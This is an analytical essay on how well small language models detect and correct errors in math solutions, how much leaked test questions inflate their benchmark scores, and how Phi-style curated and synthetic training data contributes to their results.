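Llama-2-7b-chat gave the right final answer to 72% of the GSM8K problems in the rule-based set. It can't have solved that many, since its base version scored 14.6% on GSM8K in Meta's tests. It probably copied many of the answers from the prompt. GSM8K's solutions usually end with the answer, and the rules often leave it in place, so a model that accepts every solution and copies the last result will often be right. For example, all six faulty versions of Gerald's solution still contain 50 / 10 = 5.

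Singh and colleagues kept the answers out of the solutions that GPT-4 wrote for MATHBENCH, and the small models did much worse there than on GSM8K. Phi-3-mini trailed GPT-4o by 15 points on GSM8K (83% to 98%) and by 34 on MATHBENCH (53% to 87%). MATHBENCH is also somewhat harder, so copying answers may not explain the whole difference.

The gap between models is even wider with the model-written solutions, which also omit the final answer. On GSM8K, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98% with the rule-based solutions to 84% with the model-written ones, while Llama-3-8B's fell from 89% to 34% and Qwen2-7B's from 90% to 44%. Part of the fall comes from selection, because the model-written set contains only problems that some small model had failed. Even so, Llama-3-8B, at least, was weaker at correcting mistakes than at finding them, since it flagged nearly as many of these solutions as GPT-4o but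 reached the right answer less than half as often.

The paper also reports how often a model rewrote the reasoning and still got the answer wrong, but after GPT-4o's rate it lists five rates for only four named models. Singh, Nambi and Vineet posted an earlier version in June 2024 that names GPT-4 twice in the same list, and the second mention probably stands for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If so, the rates are 17% for GPT-4o, 30% for GPT-4, 40.2% for Mixtral, 55.6% for Phi-3-mini and 80.9% for Llama-2-7b-chat, an order that agrees with the rectification scores.

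A second task asked models for a verdict on the solution and a final answer, but didn't ask them to repair mistakes. GPT-4o's average final-answer score on four of the sources was 0.76 in the main task and 0.55 in this one. Singh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o struggles to fix errors unless told to. But the prompt asked for an answer "based on the provided solution", so a model that followed the instruction literally would have carried the mistake into its final answer. Phi-3-mini's average on the rule-based solutions rose slightly, from 0.57 in the main task to 0.64 in the second. The second task may measure how models interpret instructions more than how well they repair mistakes.

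### Good solvers can be poor checkers

Singh and colleagues also tested o1, an OpenAI model that spends longer reasoning before it answers. On the rule-based solutions to JEEBENCH, the hardest source, o1 solved 86% of the problems and GPT-4o solved 38%, but they scored almost the same at detecting mistakes, at 0.80 and 0.79. Over four sources, o1 averaged 0.75 in detection, nearly 0.07 below GPT-4o.

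The paper concludes that o1 is weak at detecting mistakes, but the scoring allows a more favorable interpretation. An average of 0.75 is about what a careful checker would get if it caught every false statement and accepted reordered and shortened solutions. The paper doesn't break down o1's results by rule, which would show whether it behaved this way. o1 also answered only 45% correctly on the much easier MATHBENCH, where GPT-4o answered 87%, which looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than with its mathematics.

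A cleaner test is to give a model the same problem twice, once alone and once with a wrong solution to correct. Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *DOP* with 2,861 grade-school problems, using wrong solutions from a collection of tutoring dialogues. They marked both tasks by the final number. The last column below shows how often a model corrected the wrong solution to a problem it had solved alone.

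| Model | Solved alone | Corrected | Corrected, of those solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.9% | 81.1% | 88% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.6% | 34.4% | 41% |
| Llama-2-chat 70B | 31.8% | 22.4% | 31% |
| Llama-2-chat 13B | 20.0% | 15.3% | 26% |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 10.8% | 8.9% | 15% |
| WizardMath 7B | 70.8% | 39.1% | 44% |
| MetaMath 7B | 76.4% | 18.0% | 21% |

Every model scored lower when correcting a wrong solution than when solving the problem from scratch. A model that ignored the wrong solution and started afresh would have scored about the same on both tasks, so the wrong solutions must have misled them. GPT-4's score fell only a little, but MetaMath 7B, a version of Llama-2 7B fine-tuned on rewritten mathematics questions, lost about three quarters of its score. It solved seven times as many problems as the chat model of the same size but corrected only twice as many solutions. Training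 on questions and answers can therefore close much of the gap with frontier models in solving problems while leaving most of the gap in correcting solutions.

Even GPT-4 could be misled by a wrong solution. In one problem, Francine drives 140 km to work each day but stays home three days a week, and the question is how far she drives in four weeks. On its own, GPT-4 worked out that she drives four days a week and correctly answered 2,240 km. The wrong solution it was shown subtracted the three days at home from a five-day week and got 1,120 km. GPT-4 objected to the subtraction but kept the five-day week, and got 2,800 km, which is also wrong.

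Within the Llama-2 family, the share of corrected solutions rose with model size, from 9% at 7 billion parameters to 22% at 70 billion. But size was not the only influence, since GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardMath 7B both did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model.

### Errors of different types

In *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite correct solutions so that each contained one error of a chosen type. They defined nine types, including calculation errors, wrong unit conversions and missing steps, and made 1,800 cases from the GSM8K and MathQA datasets. Three evaluators checked a sample of 180 cases and judged that 92.5% met the requirements.

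Llama-2-7B corrected 6.7% of the GSM8K cases and 3.9% of the MathQA cases, while GPT-4 corrected between 81% and 90%, depending on the dataset and the prompt. The test may favour GPT-4 somewhat because GPT-4 generated the errors, but that could hardly explain a difference of more than 70 percentage points.

Li and colleagues nevertheless describe Llama-2-7B as comparable to GPT-3.5 and Google's Gemini Pro. This impression comes partly from detection scores on cases that all contain an error, where a model can score well by flagging everything. When asked to correct the GSM8K solutions, Llama-2-7B called 87% of them wrong but fixed very few. In a separate test with equal numbers of correct and faulty solutions, its F1 with the simplest prompt was 0.667, which is the score a model gets by giving the same verdict every time. Li and colleagues report that the open models judged almost every solution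 correct with that prompt. With a prompt that hinted at possible errors, the same models called most solutions wrong.

The larger Llama-2-13B did even worse, correcting none of the cases with the standard prompt. This is more likely a quirk of prompting than a sign that, as Li and colleagues suggest, the ability to correct errors may not grow with model size. The 13B model flagged fewer than 1% of the GSM8K solutions as wrong when asked to correct them, but 84% when asked to name the type of error. It also corrected more solutions than the 7B model in Chen and colleagues' test.

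Naming the type of error in the prompt raised Gemini Pro's correction rate on GSM8K from 12% to 84% and GPT-3.5's from 30% to 48%. Llama-2-7B, the smallest of the three, improved only from 6.7% to 7.1%, so failing to notice the mistake was evidently not its main problem.

Calculation errors were the hardest type overall. GPT-4 averaged 61% on them across the study's four tasks (detecting, locating, classifying and correcting an error), compared with 76% over all types. In MWP-MISTAKE, however, they were the easiest type for GPT-4 to catch, probably because the researchers made the errors differently. A random swap produces obvious nonsense such as 8 − 8 = 4, whereas a language model can write a plausible error. Small models may therefore score higher on MWP-MISTAKE's planted errors than they would on real homework.

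Real mistakes also vary with model size. *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems* (2025) classifies 304,865 errors made by 15 models and reports that larger models made fewer errors and that their errors were spread more evenly across types. A checker that does well on one model's mistakes may therefore do worse on another's.

### Finding the exact step

A model can detect that a solution is wrong without being able to locate the mistake. Tyen and colleagues asked models to find the step with the first mistake in each of 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to five kinds of reasoning puzzle. The puzzles included multi-step arithmetic, sorting words, and tracking objects as people swap them. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. The best model, GPT-4, found the right step (or correctly answered that there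 was no mistake) in 53% of the solutions, compared with 15% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Tyen and colleagues then tested repair separately by telling PaLM 2 where its mistake was. The model kept the steps before the mistake, generated new versions of the faulty step until one differed from the original, and continued from there. This corrected 18% of the wrong arithmetic answers without making any right answers wrong. When they gave the model the location of a random step instead, it corrected 11% of the wrong answers and made 9% of the right ones wrong. On the puzzles about swapped objects, giving the model the mistake's location raised the share of wrong answers it corrected from 20% to 44%.

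"LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location" concludes that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck and that models can correct them once given the location. The results support the first claim better than the second, because PaLM 2 still failed to correct most of its wrong answers when told where the mistake was, including more than four in five in arithmetic.

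Singh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they gave GPT-4 and GPT-4o each 100 of its own wrong solutions to MATH problems. GPT-4 was as good at detecting its own mistakes as those of small models, but its rectification score was 53% on its own mistakes, compared with 70% on small models' mistakes. GPT-4o's rectification score fell from 84% on small models' mistakes to 26% on its own. The comparison is a little unfair, since a model's own mistakes all come from problems it had failed. But any model that checks its own work faces the same difficulty, because the gap in understanding that caused the mistake is still there when it tries to fix it.

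GPT-4 corrected mistakes well when they came from a weaker model and the problems were easy. In *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner*, An, Ma and colleagues (2023) used it to correct Llama-2-70B's wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and inspected 50 of the corrections by hand. In 46 of them (92%), GPT-4 had found the faulty step and explained it sensibly, although 11 of the 46 followed slightly awkwardly from the earlier steps. The procedure kept only corrections that ended in the right answer, so 92% is not GPT-4's success rate over all mistakes.

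An and colleagues made these corrections to use as training material. Training on them improved problem solving only slightly, which shows that correcting and solving are loosely linked. Adding corrections to ordinary worked solutions raised Llama-2 7B's GSM8K score from 52.6% to 54.1%, the 13B model's from 62.9% to 65.7% and the 70B model's from 81.4% to 83.5%. Part of that gain came from having more training text. With equal amounts of text, the 13B and 70B models gained about 1.5 points each.

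### Where small models stand now

Small models improved quickly at detecting mistakes between 2023 and 2024, and size can't explain the improvement. Llama-2-7b-chat flagged 1% of the false arithmetic in the GSM8K solutions, while Llama-3-8B, which came out the following year and is almost the same size, flagged 71%.

There is also some evidence that a small model can be a good checker when trained for the job. Tyen and colleagues trained a small version of PaLM 2 to locate mistakes in four kinds of puzzle and tested it on a fifth, holding out each kind in turn. It beat the much larger version, which had only three examples in its prompt, on four of the five kinds. On arithmetic, the small version found the right step in 26% of the solutions and the large version in 22%. Both were far below the 60 to 70% accuracy at which they estimate that backtracking to the suspected step begins to help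 more than it harms.

None of these studies tested the small models of 2026, such as Limite 1B and VibeThinker-3B. These models' competition scores are a poor guide to how well they would check someone else's work, because MetaMath 7B solved 76% of its problems but corrected 18%. They may well do better than MetaMath, since they write much longer solutions and have room to test a suspicious step. However, o1 also reasoned at length and did no better than GPT-4o at detecting mistakes.

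The closest recent evidence is BrokenArXiv, MathArena's test of whether models recognise false claims. GPT-6.1 Sol clearly beats the strategy of always answering that there is no proof, but no open model does. The test uses research mathematics, where small models are weakest, so it probably understates how well they would do on school problems. Still, it suggests that in late 2026 small models are well behind the frontier at recognising false mathematics, even though they have nearly caught up on AIME.

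## How much of the score is leaked test material

Test questions that leaked into training data raised scores on grade-school problems by 8 points or less, according to the best measurement. That is far too little to account for the gains small models made between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 competition scores are harder to check, but there is no clear sign that leaks produced them. Leaks might still explain part of why small models do so much better on famous tests than elsewhere, since a model that had seen the questions could score well on GSM8K or AIME and still be poor at checking someone else's work.

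### How test questions reach training data

Developers train models on text from the web, where GSM8K, MATH and old AIME papers are easy to find, often with solutions. The usual defence is to search the training text for n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) that also occur in the test, and to delete passages with too much overlap. This removes copies but can miss paraphrases. In one GSM8K question, James writes a 3-page letter to two friends twice a week, and the task is to find how many pages he writes in a year. A language model that rewrites the question as practice material might produce this:

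> Every Monday and Thursday, Priya mails three sheets of news to each of her cousins, Ana and Luis. How many sheets does she use in 52 weeks?

The reworded question shares no run of words with the original longer than "how many", so an n-gram filter would keep it, even though both questions require the same calculation, 3 × 2 × 2 × 52 = 624. Small models are especially exposed to this kind of leak when their developers rely heavily on synthetic text.

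Semantic filters can catch some paraphrases. They turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists, and delete any passage whose list is too close to a test question's. The developer has to choose a similarity threshold, and a strict one would also delete a lot of ordinary practice material, since school problems resemble one another.

Test material can also influence a model without entering its training text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may collect training data that resembles a benchmark, or choose the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Balunovic and colleagues count that kind of selection as contamination. They also found that even new competitions can include problems similar to ones already online. AIME 2025 had 8 such problems out of 30, though most were easy and hardly affected the results.

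### New problems of the same difficulty

If a model has learned grade-school arithmetic, it should do as well on new problems as on GSM8K's. To test this, Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI paid people to write a new set, GSM1k, without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent one that needed a given number of steps. Other people solved the new problems without seeing the writers' answers, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. This and a final audit reduced 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team then removed more until the sizes of the answers matched GSM8K's, which left 1,205.

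GSM8K and GSM1k seem equally hard. Fourteen people who had 15 minutes for each set solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k. If anything, GSM1k is slightly easier, so a model's lower score on it is unlikely to be due to harder questions. Other people tried to spot the one GSM1k problem in a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. A further check used models too old to have seen GSM8K, but it is a weak control because the largest GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set.

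Scores are in percent and drops are in percentage points. A negative drop means the model did better on the new problems. The main prompt contained five solved examples from GSM8K's training questions, while the examples in the alternative prompt came from elsewhere.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Drop | Drop, alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | 8.0 | 5.8 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 82.6 | 75.4 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
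| Phi-2 | 56.6 | 50.4 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | 6.2 | 2.3 |
| Phi-3-mini (4k version) | 78.8 | 74.8 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 66.0 | 63.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.1 | 11.6 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-70B | 55.2 | 54.4 | 0.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | 0.2 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 91.1 | 92.3 | −1.2 | −0.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | −2.2 | −0.6 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the Phi and Mistral families are systematically overfitted to GSM8K, so their scores overstate how well they do on similar new problems. Frontier models showed little sign of this. A single model's drop from GSM8K to the new problems can easily be noise, since the standard error is about 2 points for a model that scores around 55%. Phi-2's drop is very unlikely to be chance, but Mixtral's could be. The stronger evidence of overfitting in the Mistral family is that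 nearly every version did worse on the new problems.

The evidence of leakage is weaker for Phi-3 than for Phi-2. Phi-3-mini's drop almost disappeared with the alternative prompt, and one version of Phi-3-medium went from a drop of 4.4 points to a gain of 0.5, so no single Phi-3 figure deserves much weight. Zhang and colleagues report that the general pattern across families held under both prompts, as it did for Math-Shepherd, whose drop did not shrink.

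### Phi-2 against Llama-2-70B

Phi-2 scored 1.4 points higher on GSM8K than Llama-2-70B, which has about 26 times as many parameters as Phi-2's 2.7 billion. It scored 4.0 points lower than Llama-2-70B on GSM1k, so its apparent parity with the larger model was partly due to overfitting. Phi-3-mini also went from 2.8 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K to 0.2 points behind on GSM1k's new problems.

Still, a model of Phi-2's size would not normally score close to Llama-2-70B. Llama-2-7B, more than twice as large as Phi-2, solved 11.6% of the new problems in GSM1k, while Phi-2 solved 50.4%. Phi-2's lead was 42.5 points on GSM8K and 38.8 on GSM1k, so overfitting accounts for less than a tenth of its GSM8K lead.

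GSM1k can't establish how Phi-2 got the rest of its score. Its problems deliberately imitate GSM8K's style, so a model trained on thousands of synthetic problems in that style would do well on both sets because of narrow training rather than leakage.

### Why frontier models hardly drop

A small drop does not mean that a model never saw the test. Suppose that a model can solve a share $p$ of new problems, and that it has also memorised the answers to a share $m$ of the public ones, easy and hard alike. Memorised answers only help on problems that it would otherwise get wrong, so its public score is $p + m(1-p)$ and its drop is

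$$\text{drop} = m(1-p).$$

Phi-2's figures imply that it memorised about 13% of GSM8K ($m \approx 0.13$). If GPT-4o had memorised the same share, its score would drop by only 0.9 points on GSM1k. That is less than the standard error of about 1 point, so testing on GSM1k would probably not detect it.

The Llama-3 results fit this pattern. The 8B Instruct model dropped 6.2 points and the 70B one only 1.4, but the 70B model already solved 90% of the new problems and had little room to gain from leaks. The formula gives $m \approx 0.20$ for the smaller model and 0.14 for the larger. That difference is well within the noise, so these results don't show that the larger model was cleaner.

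Zhang and colleagues lean towards a similar explanation. Mistral Large was the only model in its family with no sign of overfitting, and they doubt that Mistral took special care to clean the data for that one model. They think a strong enough model more likely learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test. This means leaked questions inflate small models' scores more than frontier models' scores, so the true gap on GSM8K was a few points wider than the published one.

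### Is it really leakage?

Overfitting can have causes other than leaked questions, so Zhang and colleagues looked for more direct evidence. A model tends to assign higher probability to text that it saw in training. For each model they therefore calculated the average log-probability per character of GSM8K's test set,

$$\frac{1}{c}\sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $c$ is the number of characters. Dividing by characters rather than tokens makes models that split text differently comparable.

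Scores tended to drop more for models that were better at predicting the test set's text, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (p = 0.03). The paper's abstract labels this number $r^2$, which would make the link much stronger, but the p-value fits a correlation of 0.36 across a few dozen models. If so, predictability accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks.

Several models don't fit the pattern. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Mixtral 8x22B were the furthest apart in how predictable the test set was to them, yet their scores dropped by nearly the same amount. The test set was very predictable to Llemma, a mathematical model with public training data, but Llemma barely overfitted, even though its developers had found a few GSM8K questions in the data. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops, although the test set was fairly unpredictable to it. Zhang and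 colleagues suspect that its reward model, a second model that scores each step of a solution during training, passed on information about GSM8K's solutions without the questions themselves. Leakage is probably part of the explanation for the drops, but not all of it.

### Asking models to finish the solution

Singh and colleagues, who built the MWP-MISTAKE set of faulty solutions, found the opposite pattern, with signs of contamination in GPT-4o and little or none in Phi-3-mini and Llama-2-7b-chat. They gave each model a question and the first half of a solution, then used two prompts to request the second half. The guided prompt names the dataset and the test split and requests the text exactly as it appears there. The general prompt requests only a suitable ending. If the guided prompt produces an ending much closer to the original, the model may have memorised the solution.

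ROUGE-L measures how close two texts are by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the texts have $a$ and $b$ words, the usual balanced score is $2L/(a+b)$. For example, the longest common sequence in "he runs 540 meters a week" and "in a week he runs 540 meters" is "he runs 540 meters", so the score is $2 \times 4/(6+7) \approx 0.62$.

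In the paper's main example, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. GPT-4o's ending scored 0.79 with the guided prompt and 0.30 with the general one. The guided ending is nearly identical to the original, though Singh and colleagues call it an exact copy. GPT-4o wrote 60 × 9 instead of 9 × 60 and added "in a week". It also reproduced GSM8K's unusual format, which repeats each calculation inside double angle brackets. A model could have learned that format from GSM8K's training questions, which are meant for developers to use. The fine-tuned Llama-3-8B also used the brackets, and its score rose from 0.22 to 0.53.

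Small models wrote some of the solutions for MWP-MISTAKE, so GPT-4o can't have memorised them. This makes them a useful control, though the paper doesn't use them as one. The table gives the guided score minus the general score for these solutions and for the rule-based set, which contains the datasets' own solutions.

| Model | GSM8K, rule-based | GSM8K, model-written | MATH, rule-based | MATH, model-written |
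|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

On MATH, naming the dataset brought GPT-4o's endings 0.13 closer to solutions it had never seen, which memorization can't explain. Length is a likelier cause. GPT-4o's corrected solutions to MATH problems averaged 147 words, compared with 79 for GPT-4, and naming the dataset may have made GPT-4o more concise. On GSM8K, the difference between the two kinds of solution is larger, so GPT-4o and GPT-4 had probably learned either its test solutions or their style.

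The guided prompt could also miss leakage in small models, which may gain from having seen a question without being able to recite its solution.

The two methods reach conflicting conclusions partly because they measure different things. GSM1k measures how much a public test inflates a model's score, while the guided prompt is used to check for signs that the model has memorized parts of the test. GPT-4o could easily have memorized some of the test and gained almost nothing from it, because it can solve nearly all the problems anyway. GSM1k is therefore more useful for comparing scores.

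### Altered versions of old problems

Altering old problems takes less work than writing new ones. GSM-Symbolic does this with GSM8K, and one of its variants adds an irrelevant clause. MATH-Perturb makes harder changes to MATH problems. Balunovic and colleagues object that an altered problem still depends on the same underlying reasoning, so a model that has memorised the method can pass. An irrelevant clause may also confuse a model that has never seen the original, so a failure isn't proof of leakage.

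Singh and colleagues measured how much models' scores changed across SVAMP's variations on simple arithmetic problems. Some variations alter the question and others only the structure. The largest change was 8 points for GPT-4o and 4 for Llama-3-70B. Among the small models, it was 7 for Llama-3-8B and 9 for Phi-3-mini, but 20 for Qwen2-7B. Small models were slightly more sensitive on the whole, but SVAMP and its variations have been public since 2021, so this is weak evidence about leakage either way.

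### Fresh competitions as a control

New competitions avoid most of these difficulties, because a model can't have trained on problems that didn't exist yet. Balunovic and colleagues used AIME 2025 to check models' scores on AIME 2024. To correct for differences in difficulty, they matched the two years by the scores of human entrants at the same rank. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this comparison predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B, from Alibaba's Qwen team, scored about 40 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, possibly because fewer people include that competition in training data.

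Many developers build small reasoning models on top of Qwen models. In 2025, researchers reported that Qwen2.5 could complete MATH-500 questions from partial text. Further training that raises a Qwen2.5 model's MATH-500 score may therefore be drawing out memorized answers instead of teaching mathematics. VibeThinker-3B starts from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, so this doubt would apply to its scores on older tests, but not to its score on AIME 2026, which took place long after Qwen2.5 came out.

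For the 2026 competitions, the release dates in Prignano and colleagues' comparison provide a control. All scores are percentages from their own tests.

| Model | Released | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Feb. 2025 | HMMT Feb. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-1.5B | Nov. 2025 | 72.9 | 70.9 | 50.5 | 47.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | Nov. 2025 | 68.0 | 69.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | Nov. 2025 | 39.4 | 44.3 | 27.9 | 31.9 |
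| Qwen3.5-9B | Feb. 2026 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 83.0 | 70.4 |
| VibeThinker-3B | June 2026 | 92.2 | 93.9 | 88.2 | 79.0 |
| Limite 1B | Sept. 2026 | 90.2 | 94.0 | 91.4 | 83.6 |

The three models from November 2025 can't have been trained on the 2026 competition papers, and they did about as well on them as on the 2025 papers. Qwen3.5-9B scored 90.4% on AIME 2026. It came out in the same month as the competitions, almost certainly too soon for its developers to have trained it on them, so a small model can evidently reach 90% on an AIME paper that wasn't in its training data.

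VibeThinker-3B and Limite came out four and seven months after the competitions, so the dates don't rule out leakage. Their scores rose by 1.7 and 3.8 points from AIME 2025 to AIME 2026, which is within the range of changes for the November models. On HMMT they fell by 9.3 and 7.7 points, less than Qwen3.5-9B did. Neither result suggests that the 2026 problems in particular had leaked, but this comparison wouldn't reveal a leak of both years' problems.

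### What the developers did to keep tests out

Xu and colleagues filtered VibeThinker-3B's training data to remove samples that shared n-grams with the test sets. They also expanded the data by rewriting questions from existing collections, changing the concepts, the constraints or the outline of the solution. N-gram filters can miss questions rewritten this way. Their report doesn't give a cutoff date for the data, so some of the original questions could have come from the 2026 competitions.

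The VibeThinker-3B report's best evidence against memorisation comes from programming. The model made four attempts at each of 32 problems from LeetCode contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. It passed 123 of the 128 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed 122. The last contest took place about two weeks before the report came out, which left little time to train on its problems. The results show that the model can solve new problems, but they aren't a check on its AIME score.

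Prignano and colleagues were more thorough with Limite. They compared the pretraining data with every benchmark in their report, filtering first for shared wording and then, more lightly, for shared meaning. They filtered the data for later training stages the same way. Most of the pretraining data stops around the end of 2025, but a small fraction of the web pages dates from early 2026.

Limite's scores before its later training give some evidence that the pretraining data didn't contain leaked test problems. With a prompt that started its thinking, the final pretrained version scored 15.5% on AIME 2024, 23.9% on AIME 2025 and 16.9% on AIME 2026. Leaked exams would probably have raised the scores for both older years, which had been online for longer. Only the 2025 score is higher than the 2026 score, and a difference of seven points between two sets of 30 problems could easily be chance.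 The team also trained three copies of this version a little further on its best data and averaged them. The averaged model scored almost the same on all three years (33.3%, 32.9% and 34.1%).

Leakage is harder to rule out in the later training stages. Limite learned from 5.5 million solutions that VibeThinker-3B wrote to publicly available problems, and Prignano and colleagues don't say when those problems were collected. A paraphrased test question that went undetected could matter, because one leaked question can add up to 3.3 points on a 30-question exam. They also justify their choice of one intermediate version of Limite by its results on the benchmarks, including AIME 2026. This is the indirect leakage that Zhang and colleagues describe, though choosing between a few versions is unlikely to add more than a point or two.

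Prignano and colleagues tested VibeThinker-3B themselves and got a score within half a point of the one Xu and colleagues had published. This rules out a generous grader or a lucky run as the explanation for the published score, but not memorisation, because a model that had memorised the exam would score just as well the second time. Prignano and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since VibeThinker-3B was Limite's main teacher.

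## Training data: quality, quantity and the Phi models

If leaked questions explain only a few points of the gains small models made in 2023 and 2024, the next explanation to consider is better training text. Microsoft's Phi team has argued for it since 2023, and the scores are hard to explain without it. But "better" can mean cleaner text, more mathematical text, or text written by a stronger model, and the published experiments rarely separate the three. Fine-tuning on enough worked problems also brought an ordinary 2023 model up to Phi-3-mini's scores, so a good part of the effect doesn't depend on the pretraining text.

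### The Phi recipe

The first Phi model, phi-1, wrote computer code. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model on 6 billion tokens of web text chosen for "textbook quality" and 1 billion tokens of textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. After four days of training on eight GPUs, it solved 50.6% of HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) describes the next model, phi-1.5. Microsoft added roughly 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on 20,000 selected topics to teach it common sense and general knowledge. The only non-synthetic data used to train phi-1.5 was 6 billion tokens of filtered code.

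By the time of Phi-3, Microsoft was again taking most of its training text from the web, using filters to keep pages with a high "educational level". Training had two phases. The first used mostly web pages to teach the model language and general knowledge. The second combined a more strictly filtered subset of those pages with synthetic text meant to teach logical reasoning and niche skills. According to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024), the first phase used most of the tokens.

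The filters also removed facts. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* gives the example of a Premier League football result, which might be good training text for a frontier model but takes up capacity that a small model needs for reasoning. Microsoft calls its goal the "data optimal regime", which means choosing text to suit a model of a given size. Other developers focus on how to divide a compute budget between parameters and tokens, or train a small model on far more text than that calculation recommends. In a footnote, the team calls "optimal" aspirational and does not claim to have found the best mixture.

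Results from the larger Phi-3 models suggest that the data mixture wasn't optimal for them. On GSM8K, going from 3.8 to 7 billion parameters added 7.1 points, but going from 7 to 14 billion added only 1.4. Scores near 100% have less room to rise, which explains some of this, but the second gain is still much smaller in log-odds (0.16 against 0.60). Microsoft noticed the same pattern on several benchmarks and suspected that the 14-billion-parameter model needed different data. The pattern doesn't hold on MATH, where the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than both of the others.

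The idea that facts crowd out reasoning is plausible but poorly tested. *It's All Training* (2026), a paper from the company PleIAs, cites an estimate by Allen-Zhu and Li that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, which would give Phi-3-mini a little under a gigabyte. The same researchers found that a model's capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20 when seven-eighths of its training text was junk. That is a good reason to filter out junk, but the experiments measured only how well models remember facts and didn't test problem solving.

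Phi-3-mini does worse than its rivals on factual recall. It scored 64.0% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, while Mistral 7B scored 75.2%. But Phi-3-small, with nearly twice the parameters of Phi-3-mini, scored only 58.1%, so the training text matters here at least as much as model size. Microsoft removed football results from the training data but did not report a comparison run that kept them.

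### Phi-4 and later models

Phi-4, released in December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and nearly the same architecture as Phi-3-medium. Abdin and colleagues pretrained it on about 10 trillion tokens, twice as many as were used for Phi-3-medium, and published the data mixture.

| Source | Share of training | Distinct tokens | Passes over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
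| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Academic papers, books and similar | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

The last column is calculated from the other two. Synthetic text made up 4 trillion of the 10 trillion training tokens, but only 290 billion of those tokens were unique, so the model went through them 13.8 times. Good text runs out quickly at this scale, and training on synthetic text alone would have taken about 34 passes. The best strictness for a filter therefore depends on how long the developer means to train, since a filter that is ideal for a short run leaves too little text for a long one.

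Abdin and colleagues argue that synthetic text is easier for a model to learn from, an effect they call "spoonfeeding". A person who has already solved the milk problem from GSM8K might begin the write-up with the answer, $616, and then justify it. A model trained on that text has to predict the answer before seeing any of the steps. Synthetic solutions tend to put the steps first, because the language model writing them generates each token from the ones before it.

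The team also filtered one set of questions from websites and forums by generating several answers to each. They dropped a question if all the answers agreed, because it was too easy, or if the answers were completely inconsistent, because it was too hard or ambiguous. For the remaining questions, the most common answer served as the answer key. The team also had to take care with the human-written source text, because small errors in it severely damaged the synthetic text derived from it.

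Later Phi releases rely more openly on other models' reasoning. When Microsoft announced Phi-4-reasoning in April 2025, The Decoder reported that the company had fine-tuned it on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini. *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (Aneja, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes a compact model that also takes images and is meant for mathematics, science and reading user interfaces.

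### Equal compute, very different scores

The best argument for the Phi team's approach is the comparison between Phi-3-mini and Llama-2 7B. Training the two models took nearly the same amount of compute, but Phi-3-mini scored 82.5% on GSM8K and Llama-2 7B scored 14.6%.

Those two scores come from different pipelines, and leaks may have inflated Phi-3-mini's a little, but the gap was still 63 points on Zhang and colleagues' new problems. Training compute and parameter count can't explain the gap, because Phi-3-mini used about a tenth less compute and has about half as many parameters. Architecture is an unlikely cause, since Phi-3-mini has a block structure similar to Llama-2's and uses the same tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), apart from a few special tokens. The shared tokenizer also makes the two token counts comparable.

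That leaves the text and what Microsoft did after pretraining, which covers several differences:

- Microsoft had already fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on chat data that included mathematics, while the Llama-2 7B score is for the base model.
- Phi-3-mini's pretraining text probably contained a larger share of mathematics, though Microsoft gave no breakdown by subject.
- Phi-3-mini came out nine months later, so its developers had newer web text and stronger models to write and filter with.
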